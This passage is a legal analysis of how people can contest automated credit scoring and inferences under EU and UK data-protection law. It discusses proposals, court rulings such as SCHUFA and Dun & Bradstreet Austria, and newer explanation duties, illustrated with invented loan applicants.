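An applicant with no missed payments needs 20 months at her address to reach 540. To test whether that rule is reliable, suppose the lender had once lent to everyone with a clean record and counted the defaults. Of every 1,000 borrowers who had lived at their address for less than 20 months, 60 failed to repay, compared with 40 of every 1,000 who had lived there longer. If the lender has enough borrowers to rule out chance, people who move more often are a worse risk as a group, but 940 of every 1,000 people the formula now turns away for this reason would have repaid.

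The lender's rule predicts defaults but is wrong about most of the people it excludes, which leaves open whether it is reliable enough. In their 2018 summary, Wachter and Mittelstadt call for minimum testing thresholds before and after a company starts using a method, but suggest no figures. The duty would be most useful against a method that nobody had tested properly, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, which inferred welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly across the year.

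The lender could not have learned about the 60 defaults without first lending to people below its present cut-off. Wachter and Mittelstadt allow for this by requiring a company to meet the duty only before it draws high-risk inferences "at scale", so that it can still experiment and gather evidence. They do not say where scale begins. A national bank would plainly be covered, but a lender with 300 applicants a year might argue that it never reaches that point, even though its refusals hurt applicants just as much.

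The limit also saves companies from preparing a full justification for every idea they try. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that explanations cost organisations money and expose them to risk, but they do not estimate what the new duty would cost. A formula with two terms would need little paperwork, but a company might have to defend each source of data for a model with hundreds of features. That would be harder for a small lender to afford than a large one, since both would have to do much the same work per model.

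### Who decides what is acceptable?

Acceptability is the most original part of the proposal, but also the least developed. Wachter and Mittelstadt say that the harm to privacy or reputation should be in proportion to the expected benefit. They also say that a company should pay particular attention to invasive sources, such as mouse movements, and to data that can stand in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity. The purpose of an inference matters too, since inferring that someone is addicted to gambling in order to show her advertisements may harm her.

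They also say that companies should not make these judgments alone. They mention the data protection impact assessment as one possibility, provided that somebody outside the company reviews it. Article 35 of the GDPR already requires this study of risks before some kinds of processing. They hope for a dialogue with individuals and society, and for further work on what each sector should disclose.

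This is a serious gap by the article's own reasoning. The applicant could not contest her refusal because there was no standard for the lender to violate. Under the proposal, the lender would have to explain why time at an address is an acceptable basis for judging her. It might answer that stable people make better borrowers and that it sees nothing wrong with preferring them. She may find this insulting, and the preference may count against young people and tenants, but somebody with authority still has to decide whether the answer is good enough. Wachter and Mittelstadt do not name a body to decide this. A legislature could fill the gap by listing forbidden data for each sector, but the list would then provide much of the protection that they expect from the general right.

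They do have a precedent for such rules. From 2010, section 28b of Germany's data-protection act applied to credit scoring and similar predictions, though it was no longer in force when they wrote. A company had to use methods that were sound by the current state of science, mathematics or statistics, and data that were legally obtained and relevant to the prediction. It could not base a prediction solely on someone's address, and if it used the address at all, it had to tell the person and keep a record of the notice.

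Wachter and Mittelstadt say that these requirements closely match their own. The two sets match well on relevance and reliability. But on acceptability, German lawmakers made the most controversial choice themselves, by banning scores based only on an address, rather than asking companies to argue their case. That ban would not have helped the applicant who moved, because the lender considers how long she has lived at her address, not where it is. She would have had to argue that the data were irrelevant or the statistics unsound, and on the invented figures she would probably have lost.

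The German example also shows that a law can require sound methods without requiring that they be disclosed to the public. Section 28b was already in force in 2014, when the Federal Court of Justice allowed the credit bureau SCHUFA to keep its formula and weights secret.

### Trade secrets

Wachter and Mittelstadt consider secrecy the most worrying obstacle in practice. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, in effect since June 2018, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Wachter and Mittelstadt think this covers almost any data a business handles, including its inferences about its customers. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises the EU's lawmakers on privacy, asked them to guarantee people's rights of access and correction in the directive's articles.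 The lawmakers put the guarantee in a recital instead, as they had with the right to an explanation in the GDPR.

The conflict may be smaller than it appears. Wachter and Mittelstadt would require a company to disclose, at a minimum, what it intends to infer and why, how much it relies on stand-ins for sensitive characteristics, and any unexpected link, such as one between clicking behaviour and creditworthiness. The lender could do all this without publishing its model's weights. It would only need to say that it predicts repayment partly from time at an address, because borrowers who had moved recently defaulted more often.

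But an outsider could not check that last claim without the lender's records. Wachter and Mittelstadt write at one point that companies should justify their models "to regulators or data subjects". The choice matters here because a regulator could inspect the default figures in confidence and test the claim, while an applicant who received only the summary would have to take the lender's word for it.

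### Contesting an inference

The second half of the right would apply after the company had drawn its inference. A person could object that the inference was inaccurate or unreasonable and send further information in support. Article 22 lets her contest only decisions, not the inferences behind them. The response she could expect would depend on whether anyone can check the facts.

In an example from Wachter and Mittelstadt, a company infers that Jessie owns her home. If this is wrong, Jessie can send proof, and they expect the company to correct the record because both sides benefit from accurate data. Another company predicts that Jade will default on a loan within the next five years. Jade cannot yet disprove this because the five years have not passed. She can still argue that the company used irrelevant data, left something out or relied on a poor method, and the justification the company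 prepared beforehand would help her make that argument.

The company would not have to change its mind in either case. Wachter and Mittelstadt say explicitly that the right would leave the decision with the company. They describe the right as a way to start a dialogue and perhaps persuade the company that it is mistaken.

They limit the right in this way partly because Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. A lender must be able to turn people down, and it could not keep using any formula if every applicant could veto it. For the same reason, they reject the idea that people have rights over a whole model because a company applied it to them. A patient whose height is recorded in centimetres may correct the figure in her doctor's notes, but this gives her no right to have the metric system deleted. Likewise, the applicant could not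 demand that the lender drop the two points a month.

Freedom of expression is a less obvious objection to the right. Wachter and Mittelstadt sum up their aim as a "right on how to be seen", which, stated so broadly, could threaten people's freedom to form low opinions of others. They quote the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote that when people misrepresent their character, others "have a legitimate interest in unmasking the deception". They call the remark eloquent, although it seems to favour the lender. Their actual proposal is easier to defend because it is narrower. It would apply to organisations that use automated systems to draw risky inferences about many people, and it would require them to give reasons and listen to objections, but not to reach favourable conclusions.

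These concessions leave the right to contest weak. Under the Working Party's reading of Article 16, the applicant can already add a statement to her file, and Wachter and Mittelstadt concede that their version may not be a radical departure from existing law. The duty to justify the inference beforehand is the larger change, because the applicant could identify a specific rule that the lender had broken if it skipped this step or invented its default figures.

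The applicant who moved house could use the right to tell the lender that she had moved for a better job and paid her rent on time for eight years. The lender would have to consider this. It might decide that rent records predict repayment better than time at an address and change its formula, which would help everyone else who had moved recently. It might also reply that its figures are sound and refuse her again, and it would still have met the proposal's requirements.

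## The argument that existing EU law already covers wrong inferences and explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt think the GDPR's accuracy principle covers only the data that go into a score. Other lawyers think it also covers the score itself. If they are right, the applicant who moved house could already cite the principle to challenge the decision to refuse her.

### Can an opinion be inaccurate?

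In *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) argue that the accuracy principle applies to opinions about people, including inferences drawn by software. They define an opinion as an assertion that someone reaches by applying an "interpretative framework" to known facts to produce new facts that are probable but unproven. In the lender's case, the known fact is that the applicant has lived at her address for 12 months, the framework is the formula, and the probable new fact is that she would not repay.

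An opinion can therefore be wrong because its facts are false or because the framework used to interpret them is unreliable. Hardly anyone doubts that the accuracy principle applies to false facts, such as the missed payment in the first applicant's file. Whether it applies to the framework is more contentious. Commentators such as Tobias Herbst hold that an opinion does not describe an objective reality and so can be neither accurate nor inaccurate. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius reply that no framework gives certainty, but some are clearly more reliable than others. People trust a doctor's diagnosis over a layperson's, and British law punishes those who impersonate doctors. A diagnosis of broken ribs based on smell would rest on an unsound method and would not be "accurate enough".

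Under the regulation, data can be accurate enough without being perfect. A sequenced genome may contain an occasional error per million data points and still identify its owner, so calling it inaccurate for that purpose would make no sense. How much accuracy the law requires depends on what the data are for, and perhaps on how the harm from an error compares with the cost of preventing it. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius would borrow standards from other fields of law where they exist, such as the medical negligence standard for diagnoses. Otherwise, they say only that the required accuracy depends on context.

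A judge could therefore find the lender's rule accurate enough, because recent movers do default more often, or not accurate enough, because most of the people it excludes would have repaid. The argument would certainly work against a lender who scored people by star sign, but it is less useful against a method that works moderately well on average and is wrong about a particular person.

Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius also think the law *should* cover opinions, because its aim is to stop others from judging people on a false picture of them. They mention *Khelili v. Switzerland*, in which the police found business cards on a woman and recorded her as a prostitute. This inference turned out to be wrong. If the police had not noted where it came from, any other agency that opened the file would have read it as a fact. Companies can pass the label "high-risk borrower" to one another in the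 same way.

Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider the objection that businesses already want accurate opinions, since bad ones cost them money. They answer that a superfluous duty does no harm. A better answer is that a lender learns very little about wrongful refusals from its profits, since it never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Another objection is that a strict duty of accuracy would endanger speech that freedom of expression protects. The European Court of Human Rights has, for example, protected a Polish councillor who accused his colleagues of money laundering without proof. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius would respond by demanding less accuracy in political debate than in a credit file.

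They use the asylum case *YS and M and S*, the most difficult precedent for their argument, as an example of an opinion, but do not discuss the Court's holding that the legal analysis was not the applicant's personal data. If a lender's reasoning resembles that analysis, the accuracy principle does not apply to it. *Nowak* is more favourable to them, and they rely on it for the point that accuracy depends on the data's purpose.

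The British regulator, the ICO, takes a narrower view in its guidance. If later tests disprove a doctor's first diagnosis, the record of that diagnosis is still accurate, because it correctly reports what the doctor thought at the time. The ICO recommends adding a note when a patient disputes an opinion. This approach makes sense for a medical history, which later doctors consult partly to learn what earlier ones believed. It suits a credit score less well, because the lender calculates the 524 to decide whether to lend rather than to keep a record.

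### Accurate for what purpose?

The Court of Justice (CJEU) returned to the question of purpose in *Deldits* in March 2025. Hungary had recognised VP, an Iranian national, as a refugee in 2014 because of VP's transgender identity. Medical certificates stated that VP was born female and had a male gender identity, yet the asylum authority registered VP as female. In 2022 it refused to correct the entry because VP had not proved that surgery had taken place. In its press release on the judgment, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), the Court repeats that whether data is accurate depends on why it was collected. If the register was meant to identify VP, the entry would appear to refer to VP's lived gender identity. The Court left the Hungarian judge to check what the purpose was.

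The same approach could help the applicant who moved house. If the lender keeps her score to record what its formula produced, 524 is accurate. If it keeps the score to judge whether she will repay, which is why it has a formula, a bad forecast looks more like inaccurate data. But VP's identity was a present fact that a certificate could establish. The Court did not have to consider predictions, such as whether someone will repay a loan, which nobody can certify in advance.

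The applicant would next have difficulty proving her case. The ruling reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025) allows an authority to ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence" that an entry is inaccurate, but only evidence that it can reasonably require. Hungary's demand for proof of surgery exceeded that limit and also violated fundamental rights. A legal article, *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, describes a demanding standard for corrections, under which a person must provide objectively verifiable evidence that the replacement data are accurate. The applicant can prove that she paid her rent on time for eight years, which suggests that the lender has misjudged her but does not show whether her correct score is 540 or 600.

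In September 2025 the Court decided another case about opinions, *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español for comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers instead of names. In the press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the Court describes personal opinions as "necessarily closely linked" to the people who express them. The comments therefore related to the people who wrote them, and the European Data Protection Supervisor did not also have to examine the comments' purpose or effects. In *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, Chiara (2025) notes that the judgment does not depart from earlier case law.

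The case concerned opinions as data about the people who hold them. It did not settle the status of inferences, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. The applicant's situation differs because the lender's opinion is about her. *Nowak* is still the better authority for someone in her position, because the Court there treated an examiner's comments as the candidate's data. Neither judgment determines when an opinion about a person is wrong.

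### When a credit score is itself a decision

So far the invented lender has calculated its own scores, but many real lenders buy them from a credit bureau. This used to make it easy for both companies to avoid explaining anything. A German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, ran into the problem after a lender refused her a loan because of negative information from the bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her and told it to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

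If SCHUFA was right, no one both owed OQ an explanation and could give her one. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated her score but claimed it had made no decision, while the lender had made a decision but generally would not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The data-protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

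The CJEU (2023) closed this gap in its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023. It interpreted "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating a score. A bureau that produces a score automatically therefore makes an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, perform or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Since the bureau is now the decision-maker, it owes the person the information about the "logic involved", which it can provide because it built the model.

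The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions in principle, even if nobody objects, which settled a question Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had left open in 2017. A bureau therefore needs to qualify for one of the article's three exceptions, such as a law that authorises the decision, before it scores anyone for this purpose.

A less famous paragraph of the judgment matters more for wrong inferences. The Court held that a national law authorising such decisions must oblige the controller to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, minimise the risk of errors and correct inaccuracies. The Court took these requirements from Recital 71, which is not binding, and made them a condition that the national law has to meet. This is the best passage to cite for the view that the GDPR already regulates the quality of inferences. However, it concerns laws that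 authorise automated decisions, so a lender relying on its contract with the applicant could argue that it does not apply. The requirement that a statistical procedure be "appropriate" also concerns whether the procedure works, not whether it is acceptable to count a house move against someone.

Germany already had such requirements in section 31 of its data-protection act, which set much the same conditions for using a score as the earlier section 28b. But the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether section 31 satisfied Article 22, because the section regulated how companies use scores and not how they create them. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether it did.

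### A phone contract for €10 a month

After *SCHUFA* settled who owes the explanation, the CJEU decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) what it must contain. The case started when a mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman known as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay.

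CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything more. It had told her little more than that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this information was not enough and that the agency had infringed Article 15.

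That ruling was final, but CK still did not get her explanation. She asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the agency had done its duty, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. She then sued the city in Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to decide exactly what the agency should hand over. The court appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different people received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

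The judges wanted a check because they saw clear signs that the agency's account was contrary to the facts. The information CK had received, including a score, described her credit standing as very good, but the assessment that reached the phone company treated her as someone who might fail to pay €10 a month. The judges reasoned that if Article 15 gave her no way to find this out, any company could answer a request with incorrect information and the right would be useless. They referred their questions in February 2022 and received the answer three years later, after the Court of Justice had suspended the case to decide *SCHUFA* first.

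On 27 February 2025 the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced for her. The Court relied partly on the regulation's wording. Where the English version says "meaningful", other language versions use words meaning useful, relevant, important or intelligible, and the Court decided that the information must be all of these. It relied more heavily on the provision's purpose, reasoning that a person cannot effectively contest a decision, as Article 22 entitles her to do, without understanding the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles had argued much the same in 2017.

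The judgment's central requirement is that the company explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let her tell which of her data the company used. Sending her a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation does not meet this duty, because neither would mean much to her. The company also cannot refuse to explain its system on the ground that it is too complicated.

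For a case like CK's, the Court suggested that the national judges could accept a statement of how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court said such a statement might be sufficient but did not require it. It also did not adopt the expert's list, which depended on disclosing a formula and other people's scores.

The Court then considered two possible reasons for the mismatch. If CK had never seen the profile that the agency produced for the phone company, she could obtain it by requesting a copy of her data. If the agency had calculated one result for her and another for the phone company, it had to explain the difference and describe how it had reached the result used against her.

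The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would expose a business secret was incompatible with this, because the law requires a case-by-case decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt had feared in 2019 that secrecy would defeat most requests. After this judgment, a trade secret can still limit what a person learns, but a company can no longer use it to refuse every request.

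### Why a false explanation breaks the law

The first applicant's lender told her it had refused her because of low income, although its formula does not consider income. If she asks under Article 15 for the logic behind the refusal and the lender again cites low income, it infringes the article, because it has not described the procedure and principles *actually* applied. She does not have to show that the refusal was wrong. The answer would be unlawful even if the missed payment were really hers and 515 were her correct score.

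This is a substantial reply to the claim that the law needs a new duty of truthful explanation, at least for automated decisions. Breaches of Article 15 can attract the higher tier of fines, and she can claim compensation if the false answer caused her damage. But the duty applies only when she makes a request, so a misleading sentence in an unsolicited refusal letter would be unlawful only if it breached another provision, such as the general transparency requirement. The duty also depends on Article 22, so she could not rely on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* if a loan officer had really weighed her case and then invented a reason.

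The applicant who moved house gains even less, because a truthful explanation of her score of 524 satisfies the judgment. The Court considered whether CK could understand her score, not whether the agency had good reason to weigh her socio-demographic data as it did. To challenge the two points a month, the applicant has to return to the accuracy principle and persuade a judge that Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius interpret it correctly.

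### What national courts have done since

German courts have disagreed mainly about how a claimant proves that a lender "draws strongly" on a score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes the lower courts as generally taking a broad view. In March 2025 the Bamberg Regional Court concluded that the score was clearly decisive, based on letters from banks and the fact that companies pay for SCHUFA's scores. It awarded the claimant €1,000 and barred SCHUFA from producing and passing on the claimant's score by purely automated means. The Bayreuth Regional Court was willing to presume that a score is decisive unless SCHUFA shows otherwise.

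Higher courts were stricter that summer. In OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg held that a mere possibility or abstract danger of the score influencing somebody is not enough. Three weeks later, the Munich court agreed in OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) and saw no basis for an injunction unless the claimant identifies a decision that was actually based on the score. Both texts are advisory orders, which tell the parties how a German appeal court sees the case and carry less weight than full judgments.

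The applicant who moved house is a realistic example. According to the facts recorded in LG Bayreuth (2025), SCHUFA still kept its algorithms and weights secret, as the 2014 ruling had allowed, even in response to GDPR requests. People knew only in general terms which factors lowered a score, among them defaults, insolvencies and frequent changes of address.

In November 2025 the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the *SCHUFA* case, ruled that the credit bureau must give individual explanations of its scores. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA gave the consumer a score of 85.96 per cent and a lender then rejected the loan application. SCHUFA had not explained which factors produced the score or how it weighted them. The court found that this violated the right of access and required the data-protection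 authority to make SCHUFA give a proper answer.

SCHUFA has meanwhile changed its score. According to the consultancy PwC Legal, the new version was designed to be easier to explain and uses only 12 factors, including the consumer's age and the number of recent credit enquiries. A duty to explain can push a company towards a simpler model, although a simple model may still use a factor that people object to. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the German consumer federation vzbv expected a new section 37a of the data-protection act to provide the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring from November 2026.

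In Austria, too, consumers won early victories but the supreme court was stricter. Within two weeks of the judgment in CK's case, the data-protection authority drew it to the attention of the trade body for credit agencies in a circular dated 11 March (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The Federal Administrative Court then applied the judgment to a credit agency that denied making any automated decisions. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the court found that the agency did make them when other companies relied substantially on its scores.

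In September 2025 the privacy organisation noyb (2025) announced a win against the credit agency KSV1870, whose automated rating had prevented a man from getting an energy contract. The data protection authority found the rating unlawful and barred the agency from checking his credit that way again without his consent. It ordered both the agency and the energy supplier to explain their decisions to him within four weeks, but dismissed the complaint that the supplier had itself breached Article 22 (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

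Austria's highest administrative court has since limited when people can demand an explanation. In a ruling of 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) considered the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019, probably to decide whether he could pay by invoice or in instalments. The company could get such information either from a credit agency within its own group or from the outside agency he was complaining about. The outside agency argued that it was not enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision about him. The court agreed. He has a right to learn the logic behind a score only if the score played a decisive role in a concrete decision that significantly affected him, and the lower court had never established that such a decision existed.

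This fits the wording of *SCHUFA*, which is about scores that third parties actually use. It also recreates some of the difficulty that *SCHUFA* was meant to remove. If a shop refuses to let a customer pay by invoice, the customer may not know that a score was involved, let alone which agency produced it, and needs information from the shop before asking the agency for an explanation. The ruling does not harm someone like CK, who had been refused and knew which agency had supplied the score.

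PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) describes another scoring case that the court decided the same day. A consumer wanted to see the general statistics that an agency had used to calculate his score. He argued that they were his personal data because the agency had selected them by his age and place of residence. The court held that the score is his personal data, even if it is inaccurate, but that the statistics are not. It left open whether the agency must reveal the statistics as part of the logic involved.

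This distinction complicates Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius's argument. The accuracy principle applies only to personal data, and on the Austrian view the default rate among recent movers does not relate to any particular person, so the applicant could not demand that the lender correct it. She could still argue that her own score is inaccurate because the lender calculated it with a bad statistic. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius reason this way, since they judge an opinion by the framework behind it. No court has tested that step in the rulings described here.

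### Newer rights for borrowers, workers and others

The EU has also added explanation duties outside the GDPR. Most of them do not use the word "solely", so a company cannot avoid these duties by having an employee approve the computer's recommendation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. It also may not cover the invented lender, because the Act does not count a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote by hand, and somebody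 at the lender seems to have chosen the two points a month.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, but those requirements are in a different chapter, so the date for Article 86 does not seem to have changed. However, the rule for classifying systems as high-risk was also postponed, and a company could argue that until that rule applies, no system counts as high-risk and so Article 86 covers none.

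The new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, is more useful to a borrower. If a lender uses automated processing to assess her creditworthiness, she can demand human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, a chance to give her point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her without delay that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

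The Platform Work Directive gives similar rights to people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Drivers for Uber and Ola had to go to court under the GDPR to seek such information. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A platform must explain any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and provide a contact person who can discuss the reasons with the worker. If it suspends an account or refuses to pay, it must give its reasons in writing. The worker can request a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

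| Rule | Must the decision be fully automated? | What the person can have explained |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, but a score counts if a third party draws strongly on it | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | No | The credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing |
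| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | No | The decision, with written reasons for the most serious ones |

Two of these laws also restrict what a company may infer or which data it may infer it from. The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms from using personal data to infer a worker's health, religion or emotional state, among other things. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess borrowers using relevant and accurate information about their "income and expenses and other financial and economic circumstances", and forbids them from using social networks as a source. Sector-specific lists like these could fill the gap in Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal.

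The applicant who moved house could argue that time at an address is not a financial or economic circumstance. The lender would answer that it is relevant because it predicts repayment. The wording allows either reading, and national courts have not had time to decide between them. The applicant still has a specific standard to cite, which the GDPR's general principles did not clearly provide.

### A letter that would comply

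The lender could satisfy *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and the explanation duty in the Consumer Credit Directive by sending the first applicant something like this:

> We refused your loan application by computer, and no employee reviewed it. The decision used two facts about you. You have lived at your address for 30 months, and a credit bureau, whose name and address we enclose, reported one missed payment. Every applicant starts with 500 points. You gained 60 for your time at the address and lost 45 for the missed payment, so you scored 515. We lend to people who score at least 540. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 560 and we would have approved the loan. We would also have approved it if you had lived at your address for 43 months. Your income did not affect the result. The formula can give the wrong result because it uses no other facts about you. You can ask an employee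 to explain and review the assessment and the refusal, tell us anything we should take into account, and contest our decision. If you tell us the missed payment is not yours, we will check it.

The letter can include the whole formula here because anyone can follow the sum. If there were hundreds of factors, the lender would have to leave out the formula and describe the factors that mattered most. The judgment does not require the lender to include both counterfactuals, so it could still leave out the one that would expose the false entry.

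The lender would be most uncomfortable writing the sentence about income, because under the Consumer Credit Directive it should have considered her income and expenses, and its formula ignores both. The original letter, which gave low income as the reason, was false and also made the assessment look more lawful than it was. An honest letter gives her a ground for complaint unrelated to the missed payment, and the applicant who moved house could use the same ground.

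## The argument for allowing automated decisions with safeguards

A lender in the EU that wants to refuse loans automatically must first qualify for an exception in Article 22. British lenders have usually not needed one since 5 February 2026, when part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Most organisations in the United Kingdom may now automate important decisions about people, provided that they explain each decision, hear objections and have a person review it on request. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change in the same direction. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that businesses welcomed the Commission's plans for looser data rules, while trade unions and consumer groups opposed them.

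### Why let the computer decide?

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the British regulator, lists quicker decisions, more consistent use of rules and better fraud detection among the benefits. The invented lender's formula is consistent because it gives 524 to anyone with 12 months at an address and no missed payments, whereas two loan officers might treat the same file differently. A formula is also easier to study, because anyone with the lender's records can run it again on old files and see whom it turns away. But a bad rule applied consistently hurts everyone it covers, and the ICO accepts that the advantages of automation also increase the harm when something goes wrong.

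Automation can save a lot of money. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimates that the algorithms it uses to detect fraud in Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. The department's forecast doesn't measure how often the algorithms wrongly flag people.

The best argument for allowing automated decisions with safeguards is that people who object can get a much better hearing for the same money. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR does not apply if a person really takes the decision, so a company has a reason to have an employee review each of the computer's decisions. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 loan applicants a year and pays for about 333 hours of checking. If an employee checks every refusal, each gets two minutes, which is enough to confirm the calculation and little else. If the computer refuses people alone and 500 of them ask for a review,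 each of those gets 40 minutes, and the employee can also consider what the applicant has to say.

This works only if people with good reason to object do so. The applicant whose file contains another customer's missed payment has such a reason, but she may not know it unless the lender's letter mentions the payment. Edwards and Veale's worry about relying on individuals applies here too.

Limited evidence suggests that human checking is often superficial. In a government survey cited by the ICO, 84 per cent of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, but only 67 per cent reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported. In another survey, 91 per cent of British adults were concerned that computers would increasingly take important decisions without human involvement, so it is hard for the reform's supporters to claim that the public demanded it. They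 can reply that the new law makes a human reviewer available to anyone who asks.

Businesses also want to know what the law requires. Among larger British firms, 34 per cent named regulatory compliance as one of the main barriers to adopting AI. This is a reason to make the rules clearer, but a clear prohibition would also reduce uncertainty.

### The British rules

Article 22A of the UK GDPR treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. According to the ICO's draft guidance chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), human involvement cannot be "tokenistic". A loan officer who signs off every score in two minutes should therefore not count as meaningful involvement, but an applicant cannot easily find out how long the officer spent.

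Lenders still have an incentive to add a loan officer, because they do not have to provide the new safeguards if a person is meaningfully involved. In 2024 only 1 per cent of British businesses that handled digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making, though 10 per cent of the largest did. The ICO's impact assessment explains that many organisations keep some human involvement and describe their systems as "decision support". In finance, 55 per cent of AI applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent of those were fully autonomous. The new articles do not cover the rest unless the human involvement is a formality.

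Article 22B has a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnicity. A company may use such data in a solely automated decision with significant effects if the person has explicitly consented. Otherwise the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest in using the data. An insurer that inferred a risk of depression from social media posts would probably need the customer's explicit consent to refuse cover automatically. The rule does not protect the applicant who moved house, because time at an address is not sensitive data.

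For other data, a company can automate a significant decision on almost any of the usual legal grounds, including its own legitimate interests. The exception is a new ground, "recognised legitimate interests", which covers listed purposes such as preventing crime and does not require the company to weigh its interests against the person's.

Article 22C contains the four safeguards. The company must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Under Article 22D, ministers can add safeguards by regulation. They can also specify what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could change how many decisions the rules cover without a new Act.

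### What the regulator expects a company to explain

The ICO published its draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. In the introduction, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO invites comments and promises to withdraw the previous version once the new one is final. The guidance was still a draft in June, four months after the rules took effect.

Under the draft, a company must clearly explain the actual decision, including how it was reached and how it affects the person, rather than just repeat its privacy notice. It should also identify the contributing factors, and mention any profiling and any data from another organisation that influenced the result. In ICO guidance, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" what the regulator expects. For a loan, the ICO suggests that the person might need to know what data the lender used, what period the data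 covered and which risk factors the system identified.

The applicant with the false entry would benefit from such a letter, since it would mention a missed payment reported by a credit bureau. The chapter on safeguards does not require the lender to disclose the weight of each factor or to offer a counterfactual, so she might not learn that the reported missed payment alone determined the decision.

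The British duty has one clear advantage over the EU's right of access, which a person has to invoke. A British lender must explain an automated refusal even if the applicant doesn't ask. If the lender attributes the refusal to her income, but its formula doesn't use income, it has probably failed to provide the first safeguard.

The draft also sets fairly demanding standards for human review. The reviewer should have the training to understand the system, the authority to change the result, and access to all the data behind it, and should consider any new evidence. Random spot checks do not count, because the applicant does not initiate them. The company has a month to respond, or up to three months if the case is complex. The ICO says that if reviewers often reverse decisions, the system itself may need attention. Individual objections could reveal a bad formula in this way, if enough people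 object and the reviewers feel free to disagree with the formula.

### How often must a system be right?

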